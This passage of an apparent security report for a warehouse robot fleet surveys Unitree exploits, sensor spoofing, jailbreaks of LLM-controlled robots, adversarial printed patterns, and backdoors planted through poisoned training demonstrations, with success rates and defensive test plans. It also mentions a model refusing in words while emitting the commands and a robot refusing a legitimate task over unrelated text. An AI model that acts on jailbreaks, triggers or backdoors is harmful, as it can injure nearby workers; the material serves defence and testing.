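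A wireless stop button needs a separate test with its signal blocked. If the robot halts whenever it loses the signal, someone with a jammer can stop the whole fleet. If it keeps moving, the jammer disables the button. Halting is the better choice for a robot that is stable when it stops.

### The Unitree disclosures

Owners connect a new Unitree robot to Wi-Fi by sending it the network password from a phone over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link. On 20 September 2025 the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed that anyone in range could use this step to take full control of four models: the Go2 and B2 quadrupeds and the G1 and H1 humanoids. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes this as the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid that the magazine knows of.

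Two mistakes made this possible. All the robots used the same encryption key, which Makris had published in July, and anyone who had it could pass as an authorised user. The robot then inserted the network name and password into a system command without checking them. Much as in SQL injection, an attacker could enter a command in their place, and the robot would run it with full privileges.

Together, the mistakes would let one robot infect another. A compromised robot has a Bluetooth radio and a key that works on every similar robot, so it can find another one nearby and repeat the attack. Separate keys would have contained the damage, because one robot's key would not work on its neighbours. Proper input checks would also have helped, since an attacker with the key could then have changed the Wi-Fi settings but not run programs. In 2025 the spread was still a prediction, as the published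 demonstration only restarted a robot.

Unitree, the maker, was slow to respond. AHA!, a US group of security researchers, reports in *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) that the finders first contacted Unitree on 14 May and that the company indicated on 20 July that a fix might take years. IEEE Spectrum reports that Unitree then stopped replying. On 29 September, after the flaws had become public, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. AHA! confirmed on 7 October that recent updates had not fixed the flaw it was tracking.

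A similar problem had come up before. In April, Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reported that an earlier Unitree robot could be reached through a third-party cloud service. Unitree replied that hackers had illegally obtained the service's management key, and that newer models such as the Go2 were unaffected. The backdoor was indeed absent from the newer models, but the September flaws affected them.

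INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes how an attacker could obtain the key material protecting Unitree's updates, alter an update and have the robot trust it. The problem appeared to affect every model Unitree sold in February 2026, although nobody had published a way to deliver an altered update. Encryption is the wrong way to protect updates from tampering if every robot must hold the secret key that decrypts them. A digital signature avoids this problem because an attacker can't use the public key stored in the robot to sign a false update.

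*Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) describes two new ways to take over the G1, which the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed in August 2026. One starts on the local network and uses a badly checked file upload in the robot's chatbot service. The other starts over Bluetooth. The robot would send an encrypted copy of its key to any device in range, and Unitree's cloud would decrypt it for anyone with a free account, without checking who owned the robot. Laflamme used the key and further errors in the robot's software to gain full control.

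Laflamme also showed that a compromised G1 could attack another, though the test involved only two robots in one room. A threat map can therefore list robot-to-robot infection as demonstrated, but how fast and how far it would spread in a large fleet is still unknown. Laflamme says an intruder with this much control could disable collision detection or replace the AI models on board. Checking the hash of the weights would help little if the check ran on the same computer, because the intruder could change the result.

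Unitree handled this disclosure much better. It added the missing ownership check to its cloud in July and paid Laflamme $5,000, and Laflamme called the cooperation close to ideal. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that the new check closed the route into other people's robots. But as of 27 August, no firmware release had been confirmed to fix either flaw. The robot still accepted some Bluetooth messages without pairing, the memory error remained, and owners could still recover the keys of their own robots. If a company had 200 robots on one account, someone who stole that account could probably obtain every key. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected.

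Researchers concentrate on Unitree's robots because they are affordable and easy to buy, according to IEEE Spectrum, so these cases don't show that the robots are less secure than others. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, call the G1's security architecture the most mature they have seen in commercial robotics. A costly robot may have no published flaws because nobody has examined it. The warehouse company should ask its supplier whether each robot has its own key, who can sign an update and how long the last serious flaw took to fix.

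While waiting for a fix, an owner can put the robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network and switch off Bluetooth, though the second step may be difficult. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the security firm Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that owners have to hack a Unitree robot "to secure it for real".

### Data that a robot sends to its maker

A robot can also leak information while working as its maker intended. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), the G1 connected to two outside servers on Chinese networks within five seconds of starting. Every 300 seconds it sent a report of about 4.5 KB with its battery state, joint positions and temperatures, orientation and a list of running services. Mayoral-Vilches found no privacy notice, request for consent or way to opt out, and argues that this breaks European data protection law.

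The study is less convincing about spying. It describes the robot as a surveillance platform that can send sound, video and maps of a building to its maker, and the robot has the microphones, cameras and streaming software to do so. But Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge in their shorter account that their limited inspection could not confirm that such recordings left the robot.

The amount of traffic also suggests status reports. In a ten-minute capture, the robot sent about 187 KB to one server and 27 KB to the other, an average of roughly 2.9 kilobits per second, which is far too little for ordinary video. The study also gives sustained rates of 1.03 and 0.39 megabits per second, but these were probably momentary speeds, since at those rates the ten-minute total would have exceeded 100 MB. A short capture can't rule out recordings at other times, so a threat map should mark status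 reports as demonstrated and covert audio or video as feasible.

Even status reports can be sensitive, because a competitor could use joint positions and hours of use to work out how busy a warehouse is. The company should record all traffic from one robot for at least a full working day, including a restart and an update, and ask the supplier to explain each destination. It can then use the firewall to block traffic to any destination the supplier hasn't explained. An update might add a destination or change what the robot sends, so the company should repeat the recording after each one.

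### Faked sensor signals

An attacker who can't get into a robot's computer may still be able to deceive its sensors from outside. This section covers false signals such as laser pulses, radio waves and sound. Misleading objects and text that a camera records correctly belong in tests of the AI model.

#### Laser ranging

A laser ranging sensor, or lidar, sends out a pulse of light and measures how long the echo takes to return:

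distance = speed of light × time ÷ 2

A lidar echo after 100 nanoseconds means an object is about 15 metres away. If an attacker fires a pulse that arrives after 50 nanoseconds, an unprotected sensor may record an object at 7.5 metres. Many robots also use lidar to work out where they are by matching each scan against earlier ones. Enough false points can make the software match the scans wrongly and miscalculate the robot's position.

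In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) tested this on a sensor rig resembling that of a mobile robot, in an indoor space whose walls and objects should have made the rig's position easy to determine. They aimed a laser at the lidar and fed the recorded data to three positioning programs. Nearly all the runs ended with a position error of at least 3 metres. The 100 runs for each recording repeated the software processing with different random settings, not the physical attack. The attacker also needed to know the robot's route and the sensor's scan pattern.

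Mirrors can create false objects in lidar data without electronics. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), researchers manually drove a vehicle towards a set of mirrors at 8 km/h from about 20 metres away. Six mirrors produced a dense cluster of lidar points about the size and shape of a vehicle. Shiny surfaces in a warehouse may do this by accident, so the company should test for false objects even if it expects no attack.

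New sensors can reject some false pulses by giving the real ones a recognisable pattern. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) describes a prototype chip tested with a pedestrian 40 metres away. Under attack, every measurement failed without the protection, but with it 73% succeeded and the pedestrian reappeared in the scan. The researchers applied the check to recorded data, so they haven't yet shown that it works fast enough for a moving robot.

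#### Satellite positioning

Civilian GPS signals carry no proof of who sent them, so an attacker can broadcast a stronger imitation and the receiver will calculate its position from the imitation. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) notes that most defences ignore shifts of less than 10 metres, because ordinary GPS errors can be that large. A shift that small may not matter to a single drone in open sky, but it could put a delivery robot in the road instead of the loading bay.

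Researchers can test how well they detect real attacks on satellite positioning at Jammertest, an event in Norway where organisers broadcast false and jamming signals. *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (2025) used data from the 2024 event to test a method that compares a phone's satellite position with its network position and motion-sensor data. It counted a position as attacked only if the error exceeded 10 metres, so the test does not show how well the method detects smaller shifts.

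The warehouse company's robots work indoors, so they don't need satellite positioning. If the supplier has fitted a receiver, the company should make sure the navigation software ignores it.

#### Sound

Many robots measure rotation with a gyroscope, a chip containing a tiny vibrating weight. Sound at the right pitch shakes the weight, and the chip registers a rotation that never happened. *Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) used this effect on the motorised mount that keeps a drone's camera steady. The mount turned to correct the false rotation, which shifted the picture, and the drone's software began following the wrong person.

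The overall success rate of 95.5% for disrupting the tracking overstates how easy the attack is. Only 10 of the 110 physical trials took place in flight, and in those the drone switched to the wrong person six times and lost its target twice. The researchers had attached a sound device to the drone, which a real attacker could do only with access to it. They also succeeded without contact on a workbench, but the speaker was about 10 centimetres from the mount and played at around 110 decibels. They suggest that specialised equipment could work from more than 100 metres away, but they did not test this. The warehouse company therefore has reason to inspect robots for attached devices after outside servicing.

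#### Comparing independent sensors

The best general defence is to compare sensors that work in different ways. A laser can change a lidar's view of the walls, for example, but has no effect on a sensor that counts the turns of a wheel. Nagata and colleagues combine the two differences they watch for into one score:

D = a × direction error + b × speed error

The errors are the differences between the robot's movement as measured by lidar and as measured by its motion sensors. If D exceeds a chosen limit, the robot stops using lidar for positioning and relies on the motion sensors until the attack ends. In simulations, 96% of the alarms were correct, and the method caught 97% of the cases it should have. The researchers had to choose a, b and the limit in advance, and they acknowledge that this is difficult for an unfamiliar route. Position estimates from motion sensors also drift, so a robot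 shouldn't go without lidar for long.

Comparing two readings helps only if the same attack can't affect both. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) shows how an attack can go unnoticed when drones check their positions against one another. If false satellite signals shift every drone's measured position by the same amount, the distances between them stay correct. Adding a few drones with a trustworthy fixed reference cut the others' position error from about 10.1 metres to 0.39 metres.

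An attacker can also fake the data from several sensors at once. In *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026), false objects that matched across the camera and lidar data fooled the detection software in 342 of 400 attempts. Extra sensors add little protection if one of them can overrule the rest. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on autonomous vehicles, finds that false lidar data can lead to a collision when the software that combines sensor data relies mainly on lidar.

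The warehouse company should list which sensors each safety decision uses and which attacks could affect more than one of them. It can then feed a false reading into one sensor at a time on the test stand. When important sensors disagree, the robot should slow down and then stop. An attacker could exploit this to halt work, but a stopped robot is much less dangerous than one that has misjudged where people are.

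### Why robots are harder to secure than servers

Warehouse staff, cleaners, visitors and repair firms can all get close to a robot, whereas few strangers touch a server in a locked data centre. A cable may be enough to replace the robot's software, as it was with the Go2. The company should lock or disable service ports, seal the casing and reinstall the software on any robot that returns from repair before trusting it.

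A robot may also keep working for many years after the supplier stops supporting its software. The purchase contract should commit the supplier to providing security fixes until a stated date. After that date, the company can keep the robot on an isolated network for a while, but it should plan to replace the robot's computer or the whole machine.

Updates can also be dangerous. An operator can usually restart a server and move its work to another, but a robot may be carrying a load or standing in an aisle when an update arrives. New software can also change how quickly the robot brakes. The company should update only parked, empty robots, starting with two, then 20 and finally the rest. An engineer should measure the stopping distance again at each stage.

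Keeping the previous software version lets operators undo a bad update, but an attacker could reinstall that version to bring back an old flaw. The robot should accept older software only with a new signature from someone authorised to approve the change.

Security teams often respond to an intrusion by disconnecting or switching off the affected machine, but doing this to a robot can hurt someone. An arm without brakes may drop when it loses power, and a suction gripper may release its load. A legged robot may fall because it has to balance constantly. In *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, Sabouri (2026) calculates that a 50 kg robot moving at 3 metres per second has 225 joules of kinetic energy, about the same as a 15 kg weight dropped from 1.5 metres.

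Sabouri says a communication delay of 50 milliseconds could make a legged robot miss a step on the stairs and fall. This depends on the design, because a robot that balances using its own computer should be able to cope with a lost radio signal. Only 15 of the survey's roughly 130 sources include tests on four-legged robots, so its evidence comes mostly from other machines. The survey finds that protection for communications is already in regular use, while most defences for sensors are still experimental.

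The warehouse company should decide in advance how each robot will stop. For an arm holding a heavy box, the sequence might be to slow down, lower the box, lock the brakes and then cut the power. An attacker may control the computer that normally runs this sequence, so a separate safety controller should supervise it and apply the brakes if the robot doesn't comply within a set time.

### The rules that apply to robots

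European law is starting to treat cyberattacks as a cause of physical accidents. The table lists the dates that the adopted laws set for wireless robots sold in the EU.

| Rule | Applies from | Main effect on a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity rules under the Radio Equipment Directive | 1 August 2025 | Internet-connected radio devices must protect networks and personal data |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | 11 September 2026 | Makers must report flaws that attackers are exploiting and severe security incidents |
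| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Safety controls must withstand foreseeable malicious attacks |
| Cyber Resilience Act, remaining duties | 11 December 2027 | Makers must design products securely and fix flaws throughout a support period |

Until 20 January 2027, the Machinery Directive of 2006 governs the safety of new machines. The Machinery Regulation, which then replaces it, is much more specific about tampering. It requires that connecting another device to a machine not create a danger, that the maker protect the software and data that safety depends on, and that the machine record interventions in that software. These requirements address the kind of weakness found in the Unitree robots, where a Bluetooth connection could lead to control of the safety functions.

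The regulation may also affect the warehouse company directly, because anyone who substantially modifies a machine takes on its maker's legal duties. The modification can be digital, and it counts as substantial if the original maker did not plan for it and it creates a danger or increases a risk that calls for new protective measures. A fine-tuned model that moves the arms faster or in new ways could meet that test. The company should ask the robot's maker in writing which changes to the model it has planned for.

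The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with software that connect to a device or network. Under the part already in force, a maker must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and a fuller report within 72 hours. This duty also covers robots sold before the law took effect. Makers don't have to report a flaw that only researchers have demonstrated, so owners can't rely on the law to hear about cases like Laflamme's.

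From December 2027, makers must sell products without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings. They must normally provide security fixes for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Most of these duties will not apply to robots already on the market by then unless the robots are substantially modified. A company buying a fleet in 2026 should therefore write the same requirements into its contract.

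Requirements vary outside the EU. Since April 2024, British law has banned universal default passwords in connected consumer products. The ban would cover a household robot dog but not a machine sold only to warehouses. The main international safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, added cybersecurity requirements in its 2025 edition, and the US has adopted it as R15.06. Such standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The warehouse company can require its supplier to meet ISO 10218 and provide the results of the safety tests, including tests with the main computer under an attacker's control.

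## Testing the AI model that controls a robot

An attacker who can't break into a robot's computer or fake its sensor signals may still be able to make its AI model command a harmful movement. The attacker can manipulate the model's instructions, put a misleading sign or pattern in the camera's view, or plant a backdoor through the recordings used to train the model. Researchers have tried all three on physical robots, though often in only a few trials.

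### Two ways for a model to control a robot

In one design, a language model writes short programs that separate motion software runs. Engineers give the model a list of functions, such as walking a set distance or taking a picture, and the model combines them in response to a request. The voice assistant on Unitree's Go2 robot dog works this way, with 24 functions.

A vision-language-action model outputs movements directly, without first making a plan. *BadVLA* (2025), a study of backdoors in such models, describes the usual output for an arm as seven numbers: three for moving the hand, three for turning it, and one for opening or closing the gripper. The model then uses a new camera image to calculate the next movement. The warehouse company's robots use this design.

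A chatbot's developer can train it to refuse harmful requests, but this safeguard works less well in a robot. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) points out that an order to walk forward is harmless unless someone is in the way, so the model can't judge it from the words alone. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) adds that a model may refuse a request in words and still produce the commands for it. A chatbot would only display those commands as text, but a robot's motion software runs them. A vision-language-action model doesn't produce text that a filter could search for dangerous words.

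### Manipulated instructions

Robey and colleagues tested three systems on seven harmful tasks each, such as hitting a person or blocking an emergency exit, with five attempts per task. They compared plain requests with requests that another language model had reworded to get past the systems' refusals.

| System | Attacker's access | Plain request succeeded | Reworded request succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
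| Nvidia's Dolphins driving model | Everything, including the weights | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Jackal wheeled robot with GPT-4o | The planner and its instructions, but not the motion software | 1 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Unitree Go2 with GPT-3.5 | Voice commands only | 3 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

Dolphins only wrote driving plans and wasn't connected to a car, while the two robots acted on theirs. The language models are old, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. A simpler test in the same study is still relevant. After a refusal, the researchers repeated the request without the details that made it harmful, and this worked 32 times out of 35 on the Jackal and 34 out of 35 on the Go2. Better training against trick wording wouldn't solve that problem, because the second request contained nothing objectionable.

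The Go2 also obeyed a command to switch off its own obstacle avoidance, so that function offers no protection against this kind of attack.

The warehouse robots get their instructions from the company's order system, so an attacker would need access to that system. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) names a compromised task queue as one route of attack. The company's inventory should therefore list everyone who can write to the queue.

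### Signs and patterns in view of the camera

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, placed printed signs in front of a small robotic vehicle. Another vehicle blocked its path, so the correct decision was to stop. The researchers could query the model that made the robot's decisions but had no access to the model's weights. They designed the signs using one set of photographs, printed the signs, and took new photographs under different lighting and from different positions.

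| Model | Decided to go, no sign | Sign on the other vehicle | Sign beside the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

One GPT-4o answer mentioned the risk of a collision and then cited the sign as a reason to go ahead. These rates measure decisions made from photographs, so they don't show how often a vehicle with its own collision sensor would crash.

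Other evidence on text is weaker. *When Prompts Control Robots* adds the text directly to the model's input, so its success rates are an upper limit for a printed notice. *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (2026) reports that a real humanoid robot left its route because of a false description of its surroundings, but the researchers typed in that description themselves.

Making a robot ignore all text would create other dangers. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), an arm controlled by GPT-4o ignored a handwritten warning about wet paint, then refused a legitimate task because of words in a nearby artwork. A filter that judged whether the text was relevant handled both cases correctly, but two cases are too few to show that it works reliably. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) notes that false warnings can also keep a robot stopped, so a test should cover unnecessary stops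 as well as dangerous movements.

An attack can also use a printed pattern with no readable message. A program adjusts the pattern's colours to push the model's internal calculations as far as possible from their normal values. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *One Patch, Many Policies* with full access to one model, FastWAM, then tried the same pattern on four others. They tested a 25-centimetre square in simulation, with 400 runs per model and condition. The table shows how often the robot completed its task with the more effective of their two patterns.

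| Model | No pattern | Random pattern | Attack pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.3% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 36.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 26.0% |

The random pattern, used as a control, accounts for about half of FastWAM's loss but only a ninth of LaWAM's. A robot that fails beside a meaningless printed square has a reliability problem even when nobody is attacking it.

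The pattern was most effective under the object the robot had to pick up. At other places on the table, success ranged from 50.5% to 91%. In tasks with two objects, when the pattern was moved under the second, the robot usually still handled the first correctly, so an attacker can choose which object it fails on. Liu and colleagues report that printed copies also disrupted a real robot, but they give the figures only in a supplement.

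The results of a physical test in *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) are hard to interpret. The researchers placed a printed pattern near a Franka robot arm, which then failed 42.5% of its tasks, and they counted every failure as a success for the attack. But a backdoored version of the same model failed 40% of its tasks with no trigger present, so the pattern may have caused few of the failures.

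Attackers need less access than they once did. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) describes how to make adversarial patterns without knowing the model's design or which robot it controls. The attack in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) needs only the opening part of a robot's run, though the paper reports lower success rates on real robots. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes natural-looking patterns that steer a robot towards a chosen action, even when the attacker sees only the model's outputs.

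### Backdoors planted through demonstrations

Early results suggested that poisoned recordings alone might not be enough to plant a working backdoor. *BadVLA* reports attack success rates of around 97% in simulation, but its attacker controls the whole training process. When the researchers did nothing beyond mixing poisoned examples into the training data, the model failed every task, with or without the trigger, which a buyer would notice immediately.

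*State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) may provide part of the reason. The poisoned examples in the earlier test paired the trigger with random movements, which are hard to learn. Guo and colleagues instead used a consistent wrong movement and poisoned 10 of the 100 recordings for each task. Their trigger was a slightly unusual starting position of the arm, which a maintenance technician could set.

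The table compares this study with three others that tested backdoors on physical arms.

| Study | Robot | What the attacker controlled | Trials | Result with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | SO-101, with five models | 10% of recordings and the arm's starting position | 100 per task | Failed 89.5–98.3% of tasks |
| Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* | FANUC and xArm industrial arms | 5 recordings and an object in the workspace | 10 per task and arm | Harmful movement in 36 of 40 |
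| Li and colleagues | Franka, with π0-fast | 4% of recordings, an object and a phrase in the instruction | 200 in all physical tests | Carried out the attacker's chosen task 50% of the time |
| Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later* | Franka, with OpenVLA-OFT | The base model before release and an object | Percentages only in the main paper | Success fell from 28.3% to 5.3% |

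Zhang and colleagues used ordinary workshop objects as triggers. When one was present, the arm dropped an item while lifting it. Without the trigger, the same models completed 37 of 40 tasks, so normal use would not have revealed the problem. Their five poisoned recordings made up a tenth of the training set. *SilentDrift* (2026) used as few as one poisoned recording per task, or 2%, but only in simulation.

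It's unclear how these numbers apply to a set of 50,000 demonstrations. If the number of poisoned recordings matters most, as it does in language models, one remote operator could record enough of them in an afternoon. If the share matters, poisoning a tenth of the set would take 5,000 recordings, the entire output of two of the company's 20 operators. The company should plan for the first case until someone tests which one applies.

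Zhou and colleagues studied a backdoor in a downloaded base model. During fine-tuning, the parts of a model that process images and language change 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce movements. The researchers put their backdoor in the parts that change least. After fine-tuning on clean data, the backdoor still had a success score of 95.3% in simulation, compared with 31.7% for the earlier BadVLA method.

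The reported score of 79.8% makes the physical result look stronger than it is, because it measures the drop relative to a robot that already failed more than 70% of its tasks without the trigger. The test shows that the backdoor survived fine-tuning, which is enough for the warehouse company to take the threat seriously, but it doesn't show how a reliable robot would behave.

A video of a robot can be misleading evidence. The physical demonstration in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) used scripted movements and no poisoned model, so a threat map shouldn't list it as a test on a real system.

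### How far the results carry over

**Lighting and viewpoint.** Visible triggers are less reliable outside simulation. In physical tests by Guo and colleagues, two older attacks that use visible objects made the robot fail 36–76% of the time, although both mostly exceeded 80% in simulation. The arm's starting position worked better as a trigger, partly because it doesn't depend on the light. Zhang and colleagues also used objects as triggers effectively, but they don't report changing the lighting or the camera.

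Signs work more reliably in new scenes if the attacker designs them for several views. In a simulated drone landing, Burbano and colleagues found that signs made for a single view worked 84% of the time on that view and 48% on new scenes. A sign designed for several views worked 73% of the time, and 71% on new scenes.

The pattern made by Liu and colleagues transferred well to four other models. Older methods are less consistent. In simulations by Li and colleagues, one pattern method caused failure in every run on OpenVLA, but in 55% of runs on SpatialVLA and 25% on π0-fast. An attack that works on the company's public base model might therefore also work on its fine-tuned version, but only a test on the fine-tuned version can show whether it does.

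A change of robot body has been studied least. Zhang and colleagues showed that their method works on two different robot arms, but they did not show that recordings poisoned for one would affect the other.

### A test plan for the warehouse

The company can test the model on a fenced stand with a padded dummy in place of a worker. Three tasks cover most of the robots' work: taking an item from a shelf, doing so with the dummy within the robot's reach, and placing a box on a conveyor. Testers should use the finished, fine-tuned model and spread the trials for each condition across the three tasks.

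| Condition | What testers change | Main hazard | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Goods, positions, lighting and camera angle | Hitting the dummy or dropping a load | 300 |
| Random patterns | Meaningless printed sheets under and beside the goods | Dropping a load or reaching for the wrong place | 300 |
| Attack patterns | Sheets designed against the public base model | The same, and sudden movements towards the dummy | 300 |
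| Printed text | Labels and signs with orders or false warnings | Obeying the text or stopping without cause | 300 |
| Altered instructions | Contradictory tasks, or ordinary ones that are unsafe with the dummy nearby | Moving into the dummy's space | 300 |
| Rare recordings | Objects, phrases and starting positions that appear in few demonstrations | Any clear change in behaviour | 300 |

The last condition is a search for backdoors. Testers should prioritize things that appear in only one operator's recordings, since a trigger planted by that operator would be among them. At 30 seconds per trial, the whole plan takes one robot 15 hours. The speed limiter should stay on throughout, and testers should record each time it intervenes. If it intervenes 40 times in 300 trials, the model is not ready for use, even if the robot never touches the dummy.

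Suppose the robot has no failures in the 300 trials with random patterns. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01, or 1%

If a robot completes 300 independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1%. A robot with a failure rate above 1% would pass all 300 trials less than 5% of the time. One failure in the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

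A 1% bound on the failure rate may still be too high for a fleet of 200 robots. If each robot makes 1,000 picks a day and one pick in 10,000 has a stray printed sheet under the goods, the fleet meets 20 such sheets a day. At a 1% failure rate, the fleet would have one failure every five days. That may be tolerable if a failure means dropping a packet of socks, but not if it means hitting someone. To bring the bound down to one failure a year across the fleet, the company would need about 22,000 trials without a failure, which would take one robot nearly eight days of non-stop picking.

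The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the company repeats one pick 300 times with the same sheet and lighting, it learns about little more than that pick, so testers should vary the conditions at random. An attacker would also look for the worst sign or pattern, so passing the attack tests doesn't show that a real attack would succeed at most 1% of the time. The company should repeat the tests after each round of fine-tuning and whenever it changes a camera.

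### What the defences stop

Fixed limits on speed and force work whatever has gone wrong in the model, provided the model can't change them. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so cutting an arm's top speed to a quarter cuts its maximum kinetic energy to a sixteenth. But the harmful movements in the study by Zhang and colleagues stayed within the arms' joint, speed and force limits. A speed limiter also won't stop a robot from dropping a heavy box on someone's foot. To prevent that, the company could add a fixed rule that the gripper may open only when a sensor shows that something is supporting the load.

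**A separate safety controller.** This can react to the surroundings as well as enforce fixed limits. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes a fast filter that replaces an unsafe movement with the nearest safe one. It uses a number, h, that must not fall below zero. For the warehouse robot, h could be the distance to the nearest person minus a half-metre margin. A common rule is:

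rate of change of h ≥ −k × h

If k is 1 per second and the arm is 20 centimetres outside the margin, it may approach at no more than 20 centimetres per second. At 5 centimetres, the limit is 5 centimetres per second, so the arm slows down before it reaches the margin.

The filter needs to know where people are, so it should have sensors that the main computer can't alter. Many research versions are less independent. For example, *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) builds the safety rule into the model's own process for generating movements. It reports 82.81% collision avoidance and 81.62% task success in simulation. The test didn't measure resistance to attack, and the collision rate is too high for a robot working near people.

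A language model's plan lists named steps, so a program can check them against formal rules such as "never enter the loading bay". *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) describes such a system, which its developers tested against the attack by Robey and colleagues. This method suits robots that write plans, but a vision-language-action model doesn't produce named steps to check. The warehouse company can still check each instruction before the model receives it and reject tasks or locations that are not on an approved list.

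Controlling who records demonstrations, through named accounts and a second reviewer, should make poisoning harder, but the robot studies don't measure by how much. Many of the poisoned recordings showed an arm dropping an item or failing its task, so the company could easily check for and reject any recording in which the item doesn't reach the right place. An attacker who knew about this check might plant a movement that completes the task dangerously, so reviewers should also watch how the arm moves near people. These measures don't protect against a backdoor in the base model.

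Zhang and colleagues removed suspicious areas of the background from each camera image before the model processed it. With the trigger present, the attack worked in one of five trials, compared with three or four of five after extra fine-tuning on clean data. They also report that the robot completed its task in all five trials with cleaning, but that result is compatible with a true success rate of only 55%. The method assumes that the trigger is in the background, so it could miss one on the goods. It would also not protect against an unusual starting position.

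Defences that filter inputs can also fail by blocking normal work. When Li and colleagues added a protective instruction to their model's prompt, the backdoor stopped working, but the model also failed every normal task. The company should therefore repeat the ordinary-work trials with each defence switched on.

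## Choosing a threat schema

By now the warehouse company has a long list of possible attacks, described in its own words. A threat schema gives these attacks names that suppliers and other security teams also use, and may reveal attacks the company missed. The company will need more than one schema, because none covers weights, training data and robots equally well.

### The structure of MITRE ATLAS

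MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, publishes the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The July 2026 data file (*ATLAS*, 2026) contains 16 tactics, 101 techniques, 77 sub-techniques and 37 mitigations, as well as case studies. A tactic is what the attacker wants at one stage, such as Initial Access or Exfiltration. A technique is a way to achieve it, and a sub-technique is a more specific version of a technique. For example, Embed Malware (AML.T0018.002) is one of four sub-techniques of Manipulate AI Model (AML.T0018).

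An attack usually uses several tactics in turn. Suppose an attacker learns from the warehouse company's engineering blog which open model it uses (Reconnaissance). They log in with a remote operator's stolen password (Initial Access) and upload doctored recordings, which will still have an effect if the password is changed (Persistence). Months later they prepare an object that acts as a trigger (AI Attack Staging) and leave it in an aisle, where it makes an arm drop a box (Impact). Laying out the steps shows the company five places where it could stop the attack.

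Fourteen of the 16 ATLAS tactics link to tactics in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems. The other two are AI Attack Staging and AI Model Access. AI Model Access covers every way of reaching a model, from having its weights to being in view of its camera. Only 28 of the 101 ATLAS techniques link to ATT&CK, so most have no direct counterpart there.

Each technique also has one of three evidence levels, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) define:

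- *Feasible* means that the technique has worked in research.
- *Demonstrated* means that it has worked in a security exercise or on a realistic AI system.
- *Realized* means that a real attacker has used it in an incident.

In the July file, 45 techniques are realized, 51 are demonstrated and five are merely feasible. One case study describes a demonstration in which MITRE testers used a specially designed visual pattern to attack a commercial face-identification service. Another describes a real fraud in which a man wore the same wig in his selfies as in the photos on his forged driving licences, got past an identity check and collected at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits.

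Each case study also has a label, either "exercise" or "incident", but an incident doesn't always involve a criminal. In one incident, a security researcher found that anyone could register for the private code repository of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. Someone mapping threats therefore needs to read a case to know whether it is evidence of a real attack.

Every technique has one or more platform labels: Enterprise, Predictive AI, Generative AI or Agentic AI. Enterprise covers ordinary computer systems. Predictive models classify or forecast, generative models produce text or images, and agents use tools to carry out tasks. No technique has a label for robots.

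Filtering ATLAS by label can hide attacks that matter to a robot operator. An engineer might filter for the generative AI and agent labels, because a vision-language-action model grew out of generative AI and acts on the world like an agent. But the technique for misleading inputs, Craft Adversarial Data, has only the Predictive AI label, as does its sub-technique for backdoor triggers. These are the entries closest to the printed patterns and trigger objects that have worked on real robot arms, so the warehouse company should search the whole catalogue.

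### The entries for data, weights and physical access

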